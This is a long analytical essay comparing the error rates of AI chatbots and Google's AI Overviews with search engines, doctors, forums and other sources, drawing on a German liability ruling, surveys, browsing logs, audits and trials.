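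The injunction is preliminary. The judges treated the link to the other companies as untrue because the publishers had submitted a sworn statement and Google offered nothing substantial against it. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the publishers lost on two claims. One was that they worked with a debt collection agency, and the judges thought this claim too harmless to require Google to prove it. Google said on June 12 that it planned to appeal (Foo, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable for AI-generated false claims*, 2026), and no ruling on an appeal seems to have followed. The company called the errors "specific and narrow" and said that the overwhelming majority of overviews are accurate and that all search features sometimes make such mistakes. That may be true of overall performance, but the judges were deciding about particular statements.

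Vetrugno sees other German courts, in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, converging on the same principle by different legal routes, and the Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice. But the Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle, and PPC Land notes that it dismissed the claim because the overview turned out not to be false. According to kanzlei.biz's *LG Berlin II*, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results about imitation perfumes, so the outcome depends partly on which right a company invokes.

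### If people had written it

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, argue that a firm would be liable for errors made by human writers. They say it should also be liable if it replaces those writers with AI and the AI makes the same errors.

This argument also compares AI with other sources, but it compares the rules that apply to them rather than their error rates. A magazine can't escape liability for a false accusation by showing that its articles are right 91% of the time, or that its rivals do worse. It is hard to see why overall accuracy should be a defense for a firm that uses AI when it isn't one for a firm that employs writers.

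One objection is that no firm could hire people for this job. A magazine's editors can read every article before it appears, but Google's system writes overviews as searches come in, and no staff could read them all. If Google had to use human writers, most searches would have no overview and people would go back to the links. The Munich judges answered that Google could use control mechanisms to compare each overview with its sources. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages failed to support 11% of the claims in overviews, so this check could catch many unsupported claims. It wouldn't catch an error that the sources share.

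LG München I may have been harder on the AI in one respect than it would have been on a human writer. It classed the overview's general verdict on the shop as an opinion. German law protects even unfounded opinions, but this one lost much of its protection because it rested on a false factual claim. The court also gave Google's interest in free expression less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and no person held it. Schneier and Sanders's argument requires only equal treatment, so the court's reasoning here is closer to Evans and colleagues' view that AI should meet a higher standard than people.

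### What a strict standard might cost

People who favor the comparison can reply that if no source meets a standard, enforcing it only against AI may push people to worse sources. Suppose a regulator bans a model for getting 5% of questions wrong when the limit is 1%. The model's users would otherwise turn to a forum that gets 20% wrong and that the regulator can't ban. If they all move to the forum, false answers rise from 50 to 200 per 1,000 questions. False answers fall below 50 only if more than three-quarters of the users give up instead, and then most users get no answer to questions that the model would usually have gotten right.

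Google made a related argument in Munich, telling the judges that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search at all. Munich Regional Court I found that Google had neither explained nor substantiated this. The injunction is evidence against Google's argument, because it left AI Overviews running and banned a short list of claims about two companies. Google's later overviews had already distinguished the shop from the dubious company. The reply is also weaker against the negligence standard, which requires only what current systems should be able to do.

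It is stronger where a claim is probably true but hard to prove. PPC Land reports that Google had the burden of proving the factual accusations that damaged the publishers' reputation. A company with that burden has good reason to drop any warning about a suspected scam that it can't prove. The business behind a real scam may threaten to sue over the warning, but the customers it would have protected will rarely find out that it is missing. Limiting the rules to egregious untruths, as Evans and colleagues suggest, would save some of those warnings but also let some false accusations through.

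## What people would have consulted instead

A relative standard depends on knowing which source a person would have used without the AI model. Nobody can observe that choice directly, because the person asked the model instead. Researchers can ask people where they go for information, log what people do online, let a control group pick its own sources, or watch what happens when an AI service becomes unavailable. Each method gives a somewhat different answer.

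### Asking people

*Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines* (Mendel, 2025) reports a February 2024 survey of 2,002 US adults on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. About 96% had used a search engine for health questions and 32% had used an AI model. Those shares overlap, so they don't show which source would have replaced which. In a follow-up, 281 people who used both said where they went first: 62% started with a search engine, 14% started with AI, and 18% booked, phoned or messaged a doctor. The published results don't show what the 39 people who started with AI would have used instead. Mendel warns that people on Prolific tend to be good with technology.

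A July 2026 survey by the polling company YouGov asked a nationally representative sample of 2,494 US adults where they had first turned for health information in the past three months. Of these, 24% named a search engine, 22% a health professional, 12% a health website, 12% friends or family, 8% an AI tool, 5% social media and 2% an online forum. Because these are first choices, they are the closest available figures to usable weights for the alternatives to AI. Rescaling the six sources other than AI gives 31% for search and 29% for professionals. But that assumes people who now start with AI would otherwise behave like everyone else, and they probably wouldn't. Among baby boomers and older people, 32% went to a professional first, compared with 11% of Gen Z, and the older group was also the least likely to start with AI.

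People use different sources for political questions. For *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 UK adults in the four days after the general election of July 4, 2024. In the previous four weeks, 54% had used television for political information, 36% social media, 33% websites, 29% search engines, 28% radio, 27% newspapers and 9% AI chatbots. Respondents could name more than one source, so the percentages add up to 216% and can't be used as weights. Television is also unlikely to be what a chatbot replaces, because viewers can't ask it questions. The team's trials compared chatbots with internet search, which is probably closer to what people would have used for a specific question.

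Some surveys ask whether people used AI instead of a professional. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) surveyed 2,093 UK adults that March and found that 15% had asked a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a family doctor (GP) or another National Health Service (NHS) provider, and 25% had done so in addition. The GP was not necessarily the realistic alternative for all of the 15%. Among people who used AI for health, 39% said one of their top three reasons was being unsure whether the problem was serious enough for a GP, and some of them might otherwise have done nothing. However, 21% had decided against seeking professional advice because of something a chatbot told them, and for many of them the alternative probably was a professional.

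Gallup came closer to asking what people would have consulted instead. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report on its survey of more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 14% had skipped a visit because of what the AI told them. West Health, Gallup's partner in the survey, describes these as visits people would otherwise have made, and adds that 84% of recent users still saw a provider. The figure was higher in a Polish social media survey, reported in *Generative AI use before medical visits*. Of 519 people who had consulted AI before a medical visit, 27.7% said they had at some point skipped a visit on its advice. People who answer a social media survey about AI may well use it more than most people do.

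The alternative to AI also depends on income. Raynes and Maese found that 32% of recent users in households earning under $24,000 had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. A study that compares AI with a doctor is therefore more informative for the higher-income group. Some people in the lower-income group would otherwise have nobody to consult, as in Mollick's remark about the best available human.

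### Logging what people do

Browsing records don't rely on people's memory. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) used desktop records from between October 2024 and July 2025 to compare each of 1,008 US households that began using ChatGPT regularly with households that would start later. Searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose for the first four weeks, then fell. By weeks 20 to 30, they were down about 39% from an average of 35 a week.

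Shi and colleagues don't claim that ChatGPT caused the fall in conventional search, because households choose when to start using ChatGPT. Someone beginning a job hunt might use both heavily for a month and then need neither. The researchers therefore studied a change that households hadn't chosen. On February 5, 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. They compared 945 households that already used ChatGPT without an account with 429 that used Google's Gemini and had never used ChatGPT. ChatGPT use rose, but they detected no overall change in conventional search.

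Among the households that had searched least beforehand, searches did fall, by 3.7 a week, or 36%. This is the study's best evidence that ChatGPT replaced some searches. But these households added only about 0.11 ChatGPT sessions a week, so searches fell by about 34 for every extra session. That seems too many for simple replacement, even though one session can cover several questions, and sessions these households would have had anyway could replace more searches once ChatGPT was able to look things up.

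Browsing logs also contain clues about which sites ChatGPT replaces. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) compared browsing in the minutes around ChatGPT use with browsing by similar households that never used it, and found that Wikipedia visits were unusually rare in those minutes. If people are asking ChatGPT what they used to look up on Wikipedia, the source they would otherwise use for those questions may be more accurate than an average web page.

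Records of chatbot conversations, by contrast, show what people asked but not where they would otherwise have taken the question. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, analyzed 4.3 million conversations and could say only that people might otherwise have taken their political requests to a search engine, a government website or another person, or not made them at all.

### Letting a control group choose

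An experimenter can avoid guessing what people would have consulted by letting the comparison group use whatever sources it likes. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants had to consult an AI model. The control group could use any source they would normally use at home, and most either used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website, usually the NHS's. A comparison with Google results alone would have missed the people who went straight to the NHS website.

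This design represents the sources in roughly their natural proportions, so no one has to estimate them. Its main weakness is that it leaves out the option of doing nothing. Participants were paid and had to give an answer, whereas a person at home with a mild headache can ignore it.

Some trials let the control group use any source except AI. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, the control group could use books or websites but no language models, and a coordinator checked and recorded what they used. This is a sensible way to measure what AI adds to older sources, but those sources aren't the realistic alternative for a student who would use another chatbot if the first were unavailable.

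Other experimenters supply the alternative themselves. *ChatGPT vs. Google* (2023) randomly assigned people to imitations of ChatGPT and Google Search that the researchers had built. Building the tools lets researchers control what people see, but participants may not treat an imitation as they would the real thing.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) shows that people may not use the search tool a study gives them. The researchers were studying when people check a chatbot's answers, so they put a "Web Search" button beside the chatbot. In a pilot, the button opened DuckDuckGo Lite, a stripped-down search engine they had chosen because it shows no AI summaries, but participants abandoned it for Google. The researchers then pointed the button at Google's "web" tab, which also leaves out the summary, while a browser extension recorded every page participants opened,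 including AI summaries they found for themselves. If the researchers had required everyone to use DuckDuckGo Lite, they would have compared the chatbot with a search engine participants didn't want to use.

### Taking the AI away

The most direct evidence comes from people who lose access to AI. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten heavy users in South Korea, mostly students, to go without language models for four working days and keep a diary. They used Google instead, which they now found tiring, or asked other people, which some disliked because it felt like imposing. They also put tasks off, did them less well or dropped them. One participant gave up organizing information and was bothered by not being able to get immediate answers to whatever came to mind.

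Ten people are too few to estimate percentages from, and these ten knew that the AI would be back within days, so postponing was easier than it would be after a permanent ban. A failure at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT in November 2025, and records of what its users did that day would be useful because none of them chose the timing. But a short outage probably also makes waiting look more common than it would be if the service never came back.

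*Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* reports where former users turned after an AI tool for emotional support was permanently withdrawn. Of the 384 who said what they had relied on most since then, 27% named general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, 26% said they had sought no support, and 16% named friends, family or a partner. Only 8% named a private therapist or counselor, 5% the NHS, and 2% online forums or social media.

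These figures are about support rather than facts, and they cover only people who answered a survey. Still, few of these people went on to use a forum or a therapist, so comparing Ash with either would have missed what most of them used instead. The most common replacement for one AI tool was another AI tool. The consumer group Which? found something similar for search in September 2025, when only 37% of people who searched with ChatGPT used no other AI search tool. So the alternative depends on which tools people lose. If one company removes its chatbot, many users will move to a competitor's, but if a government bans all chatbots, more people will go back to search, ask someone they know or give up.

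### From shares to an error rate

Once the shares are known, the expected error of the alternative is a weighted average:

expected error = *s*₁*e*₁ + *s*₂*e*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*e*ₙ

Here *s* is the share of questions that people would take to a source, and *e* is the share of those questions on which the source would leave them with a wrong answer. People who would consult nothing add no wrong answers, but their questions stay unanswered and have to be counted separately.

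Suppose people would take 60% of their questions to a search engine that is wrong 20% of the time, 20% to an official site that is wrong 5% of the time, and 10% to social media, which is wrong 40% of the time. They would not look up the other 10%. They would then get wrong answers to 17% of their questions (0.6 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.17), right answers to 73%, and no answer to 10%. The table compares this mix with an AI model that answers every question and is wrong 15% of the time, regardless of who asks.

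| Invented case, 1,000 questions | Questions | Wrong with the usual source | Wrong with the AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 600 | 120 | 90 |
| Official site | 200 | 10 | 30 |
| Social media | 100 | 40 | 15 |
| No source | 100 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 170 | 150 |

The model gives 20 fewer wrong answers than the mix of sources people would have used, and it leaves no questions unanswered. But it triples the errors of people who would have used the official site. People who would have looked nothing up gain 85 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and whether that is better for them depends on how much worse it is to be misinformed than uninformed. A single average for the whole population doesn't show that the best result comes from moving everyone to the model except those using the official site, which would cut the total number of wrong answers to 130.

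The result is sensitive to the shares. If a third of the questions went to the official site instead of a fifth, and correspondingly fewer went to search, the mix would be wrong on 15% of questions, the same as the model. That shift of about 13 percentage points is smaller than the 21-point gap between YouGov's oldest and youngest groups in going to a professional first, so the same model could improve accuracy for one age group and reduce it for another.

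The error rates are hard to estimate too, because people don't take the same questions to every source. If they save their hardest questions for a doctor, the doctor's error rate will be higher on those than on a standard test, and an AI model would probably do worse on them as well. Most surveys count people, but the shares should count questions, because someone who asks ten questions a day contributes more errors than someone who asks one a month.

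### AI inside the search results

Search and AI are no longer separate sources, although the discussion above treats them that way. Yazan and colleagues point out that most search engines now include AI-written summaries, often above the links. Raynes and Maese found that 55% of people who had recently used AI for health had used AI built into a web search, such as Google's summaries. A person who googles a symptom and reads only the AI Overview could easily be counted among YouGov's 24% who start with a search engine.

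This can reverse a comparison even if the model under test stays the same. In the invented case, suppose half the people who search now rely on an AI summary that is wrong 10% of the time, while the others still use the links and are wrong 20% of the time. The error rate for search drops to 15%, and the error rate for the mix drops to 14%. The model, which is wrong on 15% of questions, was more accurate than the mix before and is now less accurate. If the summaries were worse than the links, the model would look better by comparison.

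Whether to include the summaries depends on the study's purpose. To find out whether a chatbot leaves people better informed than they would be today, a researcher should compare it with search as it is now, including the summaries. To judge AI Overviews themselves, the researcher should compare the same results page with and without them. Measuring the effect of AI as a whole on people's knowledge requires a comparison with sources without AI, and Yazan and colleagues' pilot suggests that it is getting harder to restrict people to such sources.

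## Whether AI answers contain fewer errors than other sources

To tell whether AI serves people better, we need to know both where they would otherwise have gone and how often each source is wrong. The fairest way to compare error rates is to put the same questions to an AI model and the other source and score both, but few researchers have done this. Chatbots did better than search engines in a test on foreign propaganda, and the two were about equally accurate on thousands of ordinary Chinese queries. On health questions, the size of the models' lead depends on how researchers count web pages that don't answer the question.

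### The NPR and NewsGuard test

In the summer of 2026, NPR put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. Two NewsGuard researchers had written the questions around false stories that China, Iran and Russia spread between December 2025 and July 2026. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv. Russia had shelled the monastery in June, and pro-Kremlin accounts had blamed Ukraine (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). NPR collected 180 chatbot answers, 120 first pages of search results and 62 AI summaries from the top of those pages.

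All the chatbots caught the false premise about the monastery, and overall they debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge a story in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while search engines failed on 18 of 120 pages (15%). Roughly 33 other chatbot answers neither debunked the story nor counted as failures, so the 7% failure rate doesn't mean the other 93% were good.

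NPR's scoring rule favors search. A page of results failed only if all its relevant links gave false information, so a page with four false links and one accurate one would pass. Someone who opened one of those five links at random would have an 80% chance of getting false information. A chatbot gives only one answer, so no accurate alternative can offset a false one. If NPR had scored search by what a hurried reader would take from the page, search would probably have failed more often.

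The sample is small, though. If all the results were independent, the 8-percentage-point gap would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way. They weren't independent, since one hard question could cause errors in several tools.

AI summaries debunked most of the stories but did worse than the ordinary links below them. Google's AI Overview appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and was mostly right, while Bing's summary appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those. DuckDuckGo's results fell in between. Bing probably accounts for much of the poor overall result, so that result is weak evidence against Google's AI Overviews.

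Google spokesperson Davis Thompson disputed the method, saying that many of the responses NPR counted as failures still provided useful context and links, and that the queries were "rare" rather than representative. The second objection is a good reason not to treat 7% or 15% as the failure rate for everyday questions. It matters less for the comparison, because every tool was asked the same loaded questions. But the test can't show whether chatbots would also do better on questions that contain no false story.

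Caulfield told NPR that if three-quarters of students got these questions right with a search engine, "you would be ecstatic." He may be right, but NPR didn't test any students for comparison. He also said that chatbots can find debunks written in other languages, which an English-speaking searcher would probably miss.

Chatbots may depend on such debunks more than their score suggests. Abu-Fadel also describes research by Wack and others that found models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of those that none had. A person searching the web would also struggle with a story nobody has checked, so they would probably make some of the same errors as the chatbots.

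### Right, wrong and unanswered

Between January and March 2026, Liu and colleagues put their yes-or-no questions from Chinese search logs to three search engines, those engines' AI summaries, and three language models without web access. All nine had similar accuracy when they gave a definite answer, from 73.2% to 78.9%, but they differed greatly in how often they gave one.

The share of all questions that a system answers correctly is its answer rate multiplied by its conditional accuracy. Its other definite answers are wrong. The search figures below are for the "lazy" user, who takes the first definite answer on the page.

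| System | Answer rate | Conditional accuracy | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu search | 95.5% | 75.2% | 71.8% | 23.7% |
| Bing China search | 92.2% | 74.5% | 68.7% | 23.5% |
| Sogou search | 83.2% | 74.1% | 61.6% | 21.6% |
| Bing AI summary | 82.5% | 74.3% | 61.3% | 21.2% |
| Baidu AI summary | 79.1% | 73.8% | 58.4% | 20.7% |
| Sogou AI summary | 75.9% | 74.2% | 56.3% | 19.6% |
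| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.6% | 73.2% | 55.3% | 20.3% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 65.1% | 73.6% | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Qwen-Max | 42.7% | 78.9% | 33.7% | 9.0% |

Qwen-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has the highest conditional accuracy, but it gives the fewest right answers as well as the fewest wrong ones. Per 1,000 questions, it gives 337 right answers and 90 wrong ones, while Sogou's search engine gives 616 and 216. Under Wei and colleagues' scoring rule, Qwen-Max scores higher than Sogou only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 2.2 times the credit for a right one.

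That calculation assumes that people give up when Qwen-Max doesn't answer. Some would try a search engine such as Sogou next. The table below assumes that Sogou does as well on the questions Qwen-Max doesn't answer as it does on the whole set.

| Per 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sogou search alone | 616 | 216 | 168 |
| Qwen-Max, then everyone gives up | 337 | 90 | 573 |
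| Qwen-Max, then half try Sogou | 513 | 152 | 335 |
| Qwen-Max, then everyone tries Sogou | 690 | 214 | 96 |

If more than about 79% of people search after Qwen-Max declines to answer, starting with Qwen-Max gives them more right answers than search alone and slightly fewer wrong ones. The benefit is probably smaller than this suggests, because the questions Qwen-Max declines are likely to be harder than average for Sogou too. Still, a model that often declines can be useful to try before searching, even if it is a poor replacement for search.

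By the same calculation, someone who read only Baidu's summary would get a right answer 58% of the time, compared with 72% for someone who took the first definite answer from Baidu's links. The summary reader's risk of a wrong answer would be only 3 points lower. However, the "lazy" user in this comparison reads up to ten results to find a definite answer. Many real people would stop sooner, so the search engines' answer rates are probably too high. The table also leaves out 3,711 questions for which Sogou had no summary available. Counting them as unanswered would cut the Sogou summary's share of right answers from 56% to 39%.

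The percentages overstate how well all nine systems did, because the correct answer was "yes" for 8,385 of the 12,165 questions, and a system that always said "yes" would have been right 69% of the time. Accuracy for the lazy user was above 88% when the answer was "yes" but only 32% to 45% when it was "no", which is worse than random guessing. The gap was smaller for the language models, which scored more than 77% on "yes" questions and less than 65% on "no" questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that web pages more often support a claim directly than contradict it. This fits NPR's result, since a question with a false premise requires the reader to find a "no". The near-tie in overall accuracy may therefore hide an advantage for AI on such questions.

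The answer key also isn't neutral, because DeepSeek-R1, one of the models under test, derived the answers from web passages that human judges had marked as satisfying the query. This should favor search and could favor DeepSeek-R1. Language models also decided what answer each search result and AI summary gave, and human judges agreed with them on 80% of the search results and 86% of the summaries. With that much disagreement, a spread of under 6 points in conditional accuracy is weak evidence of which system is best. The differences in answer rate are too large to be explained this way.

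### When chatbots stopped declining

Qwen-Max's caution would be unusual in a consumer chatbot today. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots left 31% of its news prompts unanswered in August 2024 and none a year later. Over the same period, the share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard blames a tradeoff in which chatbots stopped declining to answer once they could search the web, but began to treat unreliable websites as credible.

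The headline omits the share of responses in which chatbots debunked the falsehood. Subtracting refusals and repetitions of the falsehood from the total shows that this share rose from 51% to 65%. Both right and wrong answers became more common as chatbots stopped refusing to answer.

If the chatbots did equally well in 2025 on the 69% of prompts they would have answered in 2024, then the 31% they newly answered consisted of 14 percentage points of debunks and 17 of falsehoods, so only 45% of the new answers were right. Whether people gained from these answers depends on what they would have used instead, and NewsGuard didn't test other sources.

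A single month is also weak evidence of a trend. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) covers 11 chatbots one month before the alarming audit and reports much better figures.

| NewsGuard audit | Repeated the falsehood | No answer | Debunked it | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 74% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 79% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 65% |

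Large swings are normal in chatbots' combined rate of falsehoods and non-answers. The rate was 40% in June 2025, but comparing only August 2024 with July 2025 would suggest that chatbots had become far more useful with almost no downside. The small number of claims tested may be part of the reason for the swings. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026, but it used only ten claims, so one especially persuasive falsehood could move the overall rate by several points.

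NewsGuard's prompts are harsher than most people's questions. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* explains that the August 2025 audit used three kinds: neutral ones, leading ones that assume a false claim is true, and malicious ones that try to get around a model's safeguards. Results varied widely between products. Inflection's chatbot repeated falsehoods 57% of the time and Google's Gemini 17%, up from 7% a year before, while the rate for Anthropic's Claude hadn't changed.

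Chatbots' error rates also vary with the language of the question. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, report that 11 chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time when asked in English and 33% of the time in Mandarin. Those rates are for typical user prompts and exclude malicious ones, yet even the English rate is more than three times the failure rate in NPR's test that summer. The two tests used different claims and different sets of chatbots, and they may have defined failure differently. Such differences make it a mistake to calculate the gap between a chatbot's error rate in one test and a search engine's in another.

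### Health questions

*Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2024) tested four search engines and seven language models on 150 yes-or-no questions, such as whether wearing masks prevents COVID-19. The language models answered about 80% correctly, and the search engines 50% to 70%.

But the search figure is the share of individual links that gave the right answer, and a link that didn't address the question counted as a failure. Without those links, the search engines score 80% to 90%, as good as the models or better. Neither figure shows how a person would fare, because a person can skip a useless link and open the next one. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues therefore simulated lazy and diligent users, much as Liu and colleagues did later. The lazy user looked at only 1.4 to 2 results on average and did about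 as well as the diligent user, who looked at four or five. Both still did worse than the models, but the models' lead was smaller than the headline figures suggest.

The lead also depended on the wording of the prompt. Telling a model to answer as an expert usually helped, but few people would think to do that. Even with that prompt, GPT-4 scored only 68% on one of the three sets of 50 questions. The models in the study, from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and Llama 3, are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how accurate current models are.

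The evidence on shared errors may last longer. All the models got the same few questions wrong, and the search engines did badly on those questions too. In the 2020 set, 53% of the top ten links gave the right answer on average, but only 6% did on the questions that all the models got wrong. Each set had only one to three such questions, so this is suggestive at best. A separate experiment gave similar evidence. The models hardly ever failed when the researchers gave them three correct passages from Google's results, but their accuracy dropped sharply, especially on two of the sets, when all three passages were wrong. An AI system that searches before it answers will probably repeat many of the web's mistakes.

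Other health comparisons rate the quality of answers rather than counting errors. Ren and Sun (2026), in *Comparing large language models and search engine responses to common orthodontic questions*, had experts rate answers to 45 questions from five models and three search engines. The median quality score was 4.00 for the models and 3.50 for the search engines. The difference could come from better explanations, fewer mistakes or both. But Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Houston Nelson and others in which search engines gave better information than chatbots about rosacea, a skin condition.

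### AI Overviews against the rest of the page

Before AI Overviews, Google often answered questions with a featured snippet, a passage copied from one web page and shown above the links. Snippets are a good comparison for overviews because both give a direct answer in the same prominent place. Hu, Baumann and colleagues ran 1,508 queries about pregnancy and baby care in April 2025 for *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025). Overviews appeared for 84% of the queries and snippets for 33%.

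Both appeared on 322 pages, and they were inconsistent with each other on about a third of those. Most of the conflicts concerned numbers, such as how long baby acne lasts. Only 1.8% of the pairs contradicted each other outright. One such pair disagreed about eating feta cheese in pregnancy, which matters because feta can carry listeria, and a listeria infection can cause a miscarriage. When the researchers compared only the text that Google highlights, the share of inconsistent pairs rose to 41%, so people who skim would run into more conflicts.

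Hu and colleagues didn't determine whether the overview or the snippet was right. An overview can add or avoid an error only if its answer differs from the snippet's, so the overviews can't have added or avoided errors on much more than a third of these questions. Where the answers differed, the overviews could have been right nearly every time or hardly ever. They had small advantages in other ways. Raters judged 97% of overviews highly relevant, compared with 89% of snippets, and 11% of overviews suggested seeing a medical professional, compared with 7% of snippets.

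The audit also found 157 overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users, and these were worse than the visible ones. Raters judged 16% of them to have low relevance, compared with about 1% of visible overviews, and only 31% were consistent with the snippet. Google seems to be showing fewer overviews to improve the quality of those people see, and these results suggest that this approach works.

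For conspiracy theories, the alternative to an AI overview is the ordinary list of search links. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, by Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, describes an Australian audit from January 2026 that covered two such theories. One is that the trails behind aircraft are part of a secret program to modify the weather, and the other is that "15-minute cities", a plan for putting shops and services within a short walk of people's homes, are a plot to control residents. Overviews usually debunked both theories, though often in little more than a sentence calling them misinformation. But 12.5% of the overviews on 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

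Searches that used a believer's vocabulary also returned links to YouTube videos and Facebook posts promoting the theories. Kasianenko and colleagues don't give a percentage for the links to compare with the 12.5%, so it's unclear which was worse. They do show that the age of a conspiracy theory matters. Google demoted problematic results about aircraft trails after researchers complained in 2015, and the overviews now handle that subject well. This resembles Wack's finding on fact-checks. In both cases, the AI did better where people had already corrected the record.

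Google's AI Overviews rely on rather different pages from the top search links, so they may not go wrong in the same places. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) ran 3,611 health questions through Google in September 2026 and found that overviews cited only 44% of the top five links. Overviews favored commercial health publishers such as WebMD over academic and government sources, and the pages they cited scored lower than the top links on four of six credibility criteria, which cover matters such as whether a page names a qualified author. Google, however, told the researchers that overviews "operate like traditional search" in matching web content to the words of a query.

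Earlier audits had found the opposite. Xu and colleagues rated the sites cited in overviews as more credible than the rest of the first page across trending queries on varied subjects. Among the most common sites in the baby-care audit, 17% of the overviews' citations went to low-credibility ones, compared with 35% of the ordinary links. The most likely explanation is that Agnoli and colleagues compared overviews with only the top five results on health, where Google's ranking is strictest, while the other two audits used the whole first page. Overviews may well cite sources that are less credible than the top results but more credible than those at the bottom of the page.

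Good sources don't guarantee a right answer, so Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. The overviews earned 54% of the points for accuracy and 22% of those for completeness. Where the physicians had anticipated a particular false or harmful claim, 22% of the overviews made it. These numbers are worrying, but the researchers didn't grade the links the same way. Many of the questions are long and personal, so a web page written for a general audience would probably lose many completeness points too. Grading the top five links against the same criteria would make this the best comparison of AI Overviews and search so far, and most of the material needed already exists.

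### Forums and social media

In the best-known comparison with a forum, published in 2023, John Ayers and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions on Reddit with those doctors had given. Health professionals preferred ChatGPT's answer in 79% of their evaluations, but they were rating quality and empathy rather than counting errors. A year later, Samia Kabir and colleagues found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. Both studies tested models that are now outdated.

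A newer Stack Overflow study, *When LLMs Over-Answer* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses much better models. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and two Chinese models answered 363 questions about the languages engineers use to design computer chips. Engineers then compared each answer with the one the asker had accepted on the forum. The AI's answer fully covered the accepted one in 51% of cases, partly covered it in 41% and missed it in 8%. The engineers found 66% of the AI answers redundant, compared with 4% of the forum's, often because the AI offered several solutions where one would do. They still preferred the AI's answer for readability 58% of the time.

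Hu and colleagues warn against reading this as a 49% error rate, because the accepted answer may not be the only good one. The measure also treats the forum's answers as correct, so the AI could never beat them, and those answers are an unreliable standard anyway. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), people chose the better of two answers without seeing who wrote them, and their choice matched the accepted answer only 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

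The chip-design study also gave Stack Overflow an advantage by including only questions with an accepted answer. It left out every question that nobody had answered well enough to satisfy the person who asked, which in effect gave the forum an answer rate of 100%. A person with a new question can't know in advance whether the forum will answer it, and may have to wait for a reply even when it does. A fairer study would sample all the questions people post, count the unanswered ones separately, and have experts check the AI and forum answers without knowing which source each came from.

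AI compares well with Reddit on personal advice. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters judged 200 responses to 50 real posts from people seeking advice about their well-being. They ranked responses from GPT-4o and GPT-5 clearly above even the top-rated human comments, although they could often tell which responses came from AI. The study measured only how good the advice seemed, not whether it was factually accurate.

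Nobody appears to have put the same factual questions to an AI model and to social media platforms other than Reddit, such as TikTok, Facebook or X, and marked both against an answer key. This comparison is difficult partly because a feed shows each person different posts, most of which don't answer any question. Researchers could still type questions into an app's search box and score the first definite answer, as Liu and colleagues did with search engines. Until somebody does, the common claim that AI is more accurate than social media is a reasonable guess, unsupported by measured error rates.

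## Whether people end up better informed

A source can give more correct answers without leaving its users with more true beliefs. Users have to ask a good question, understand the answer and believe it, and they can fail at any of these steps. They can also do better than their source by noticing a mistake and looking again. Randomized trials capture all of these effects because they test the people using a source rather than the text it gives them.

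### How the trials work

A randomized trial assigns people by chance to use either the AI model or the comparison source. This matters because people who choose a chatbot for themselves differ from people who choose a search engine. For example, one group may already know more about the subject. Random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly between the groups, so a large gap in knowledge afterward probably comes from the tools.

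Many researchers test people before and after they research a topic, since someone who already knew the answer hasn't learned anything. But taking the same test twice can alone change people's answers. Researchers can correct for this by also testing people on topics they don't look up. Suppose that in the AI group, the share of right answers rises by 12 percentage points on the topics people researched and by 2 points on the others. Research then accounts for 10 points of the gain. If the same calculation gives 7 points for the search group, AI did better by 3 points.

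### From the answer to the belief

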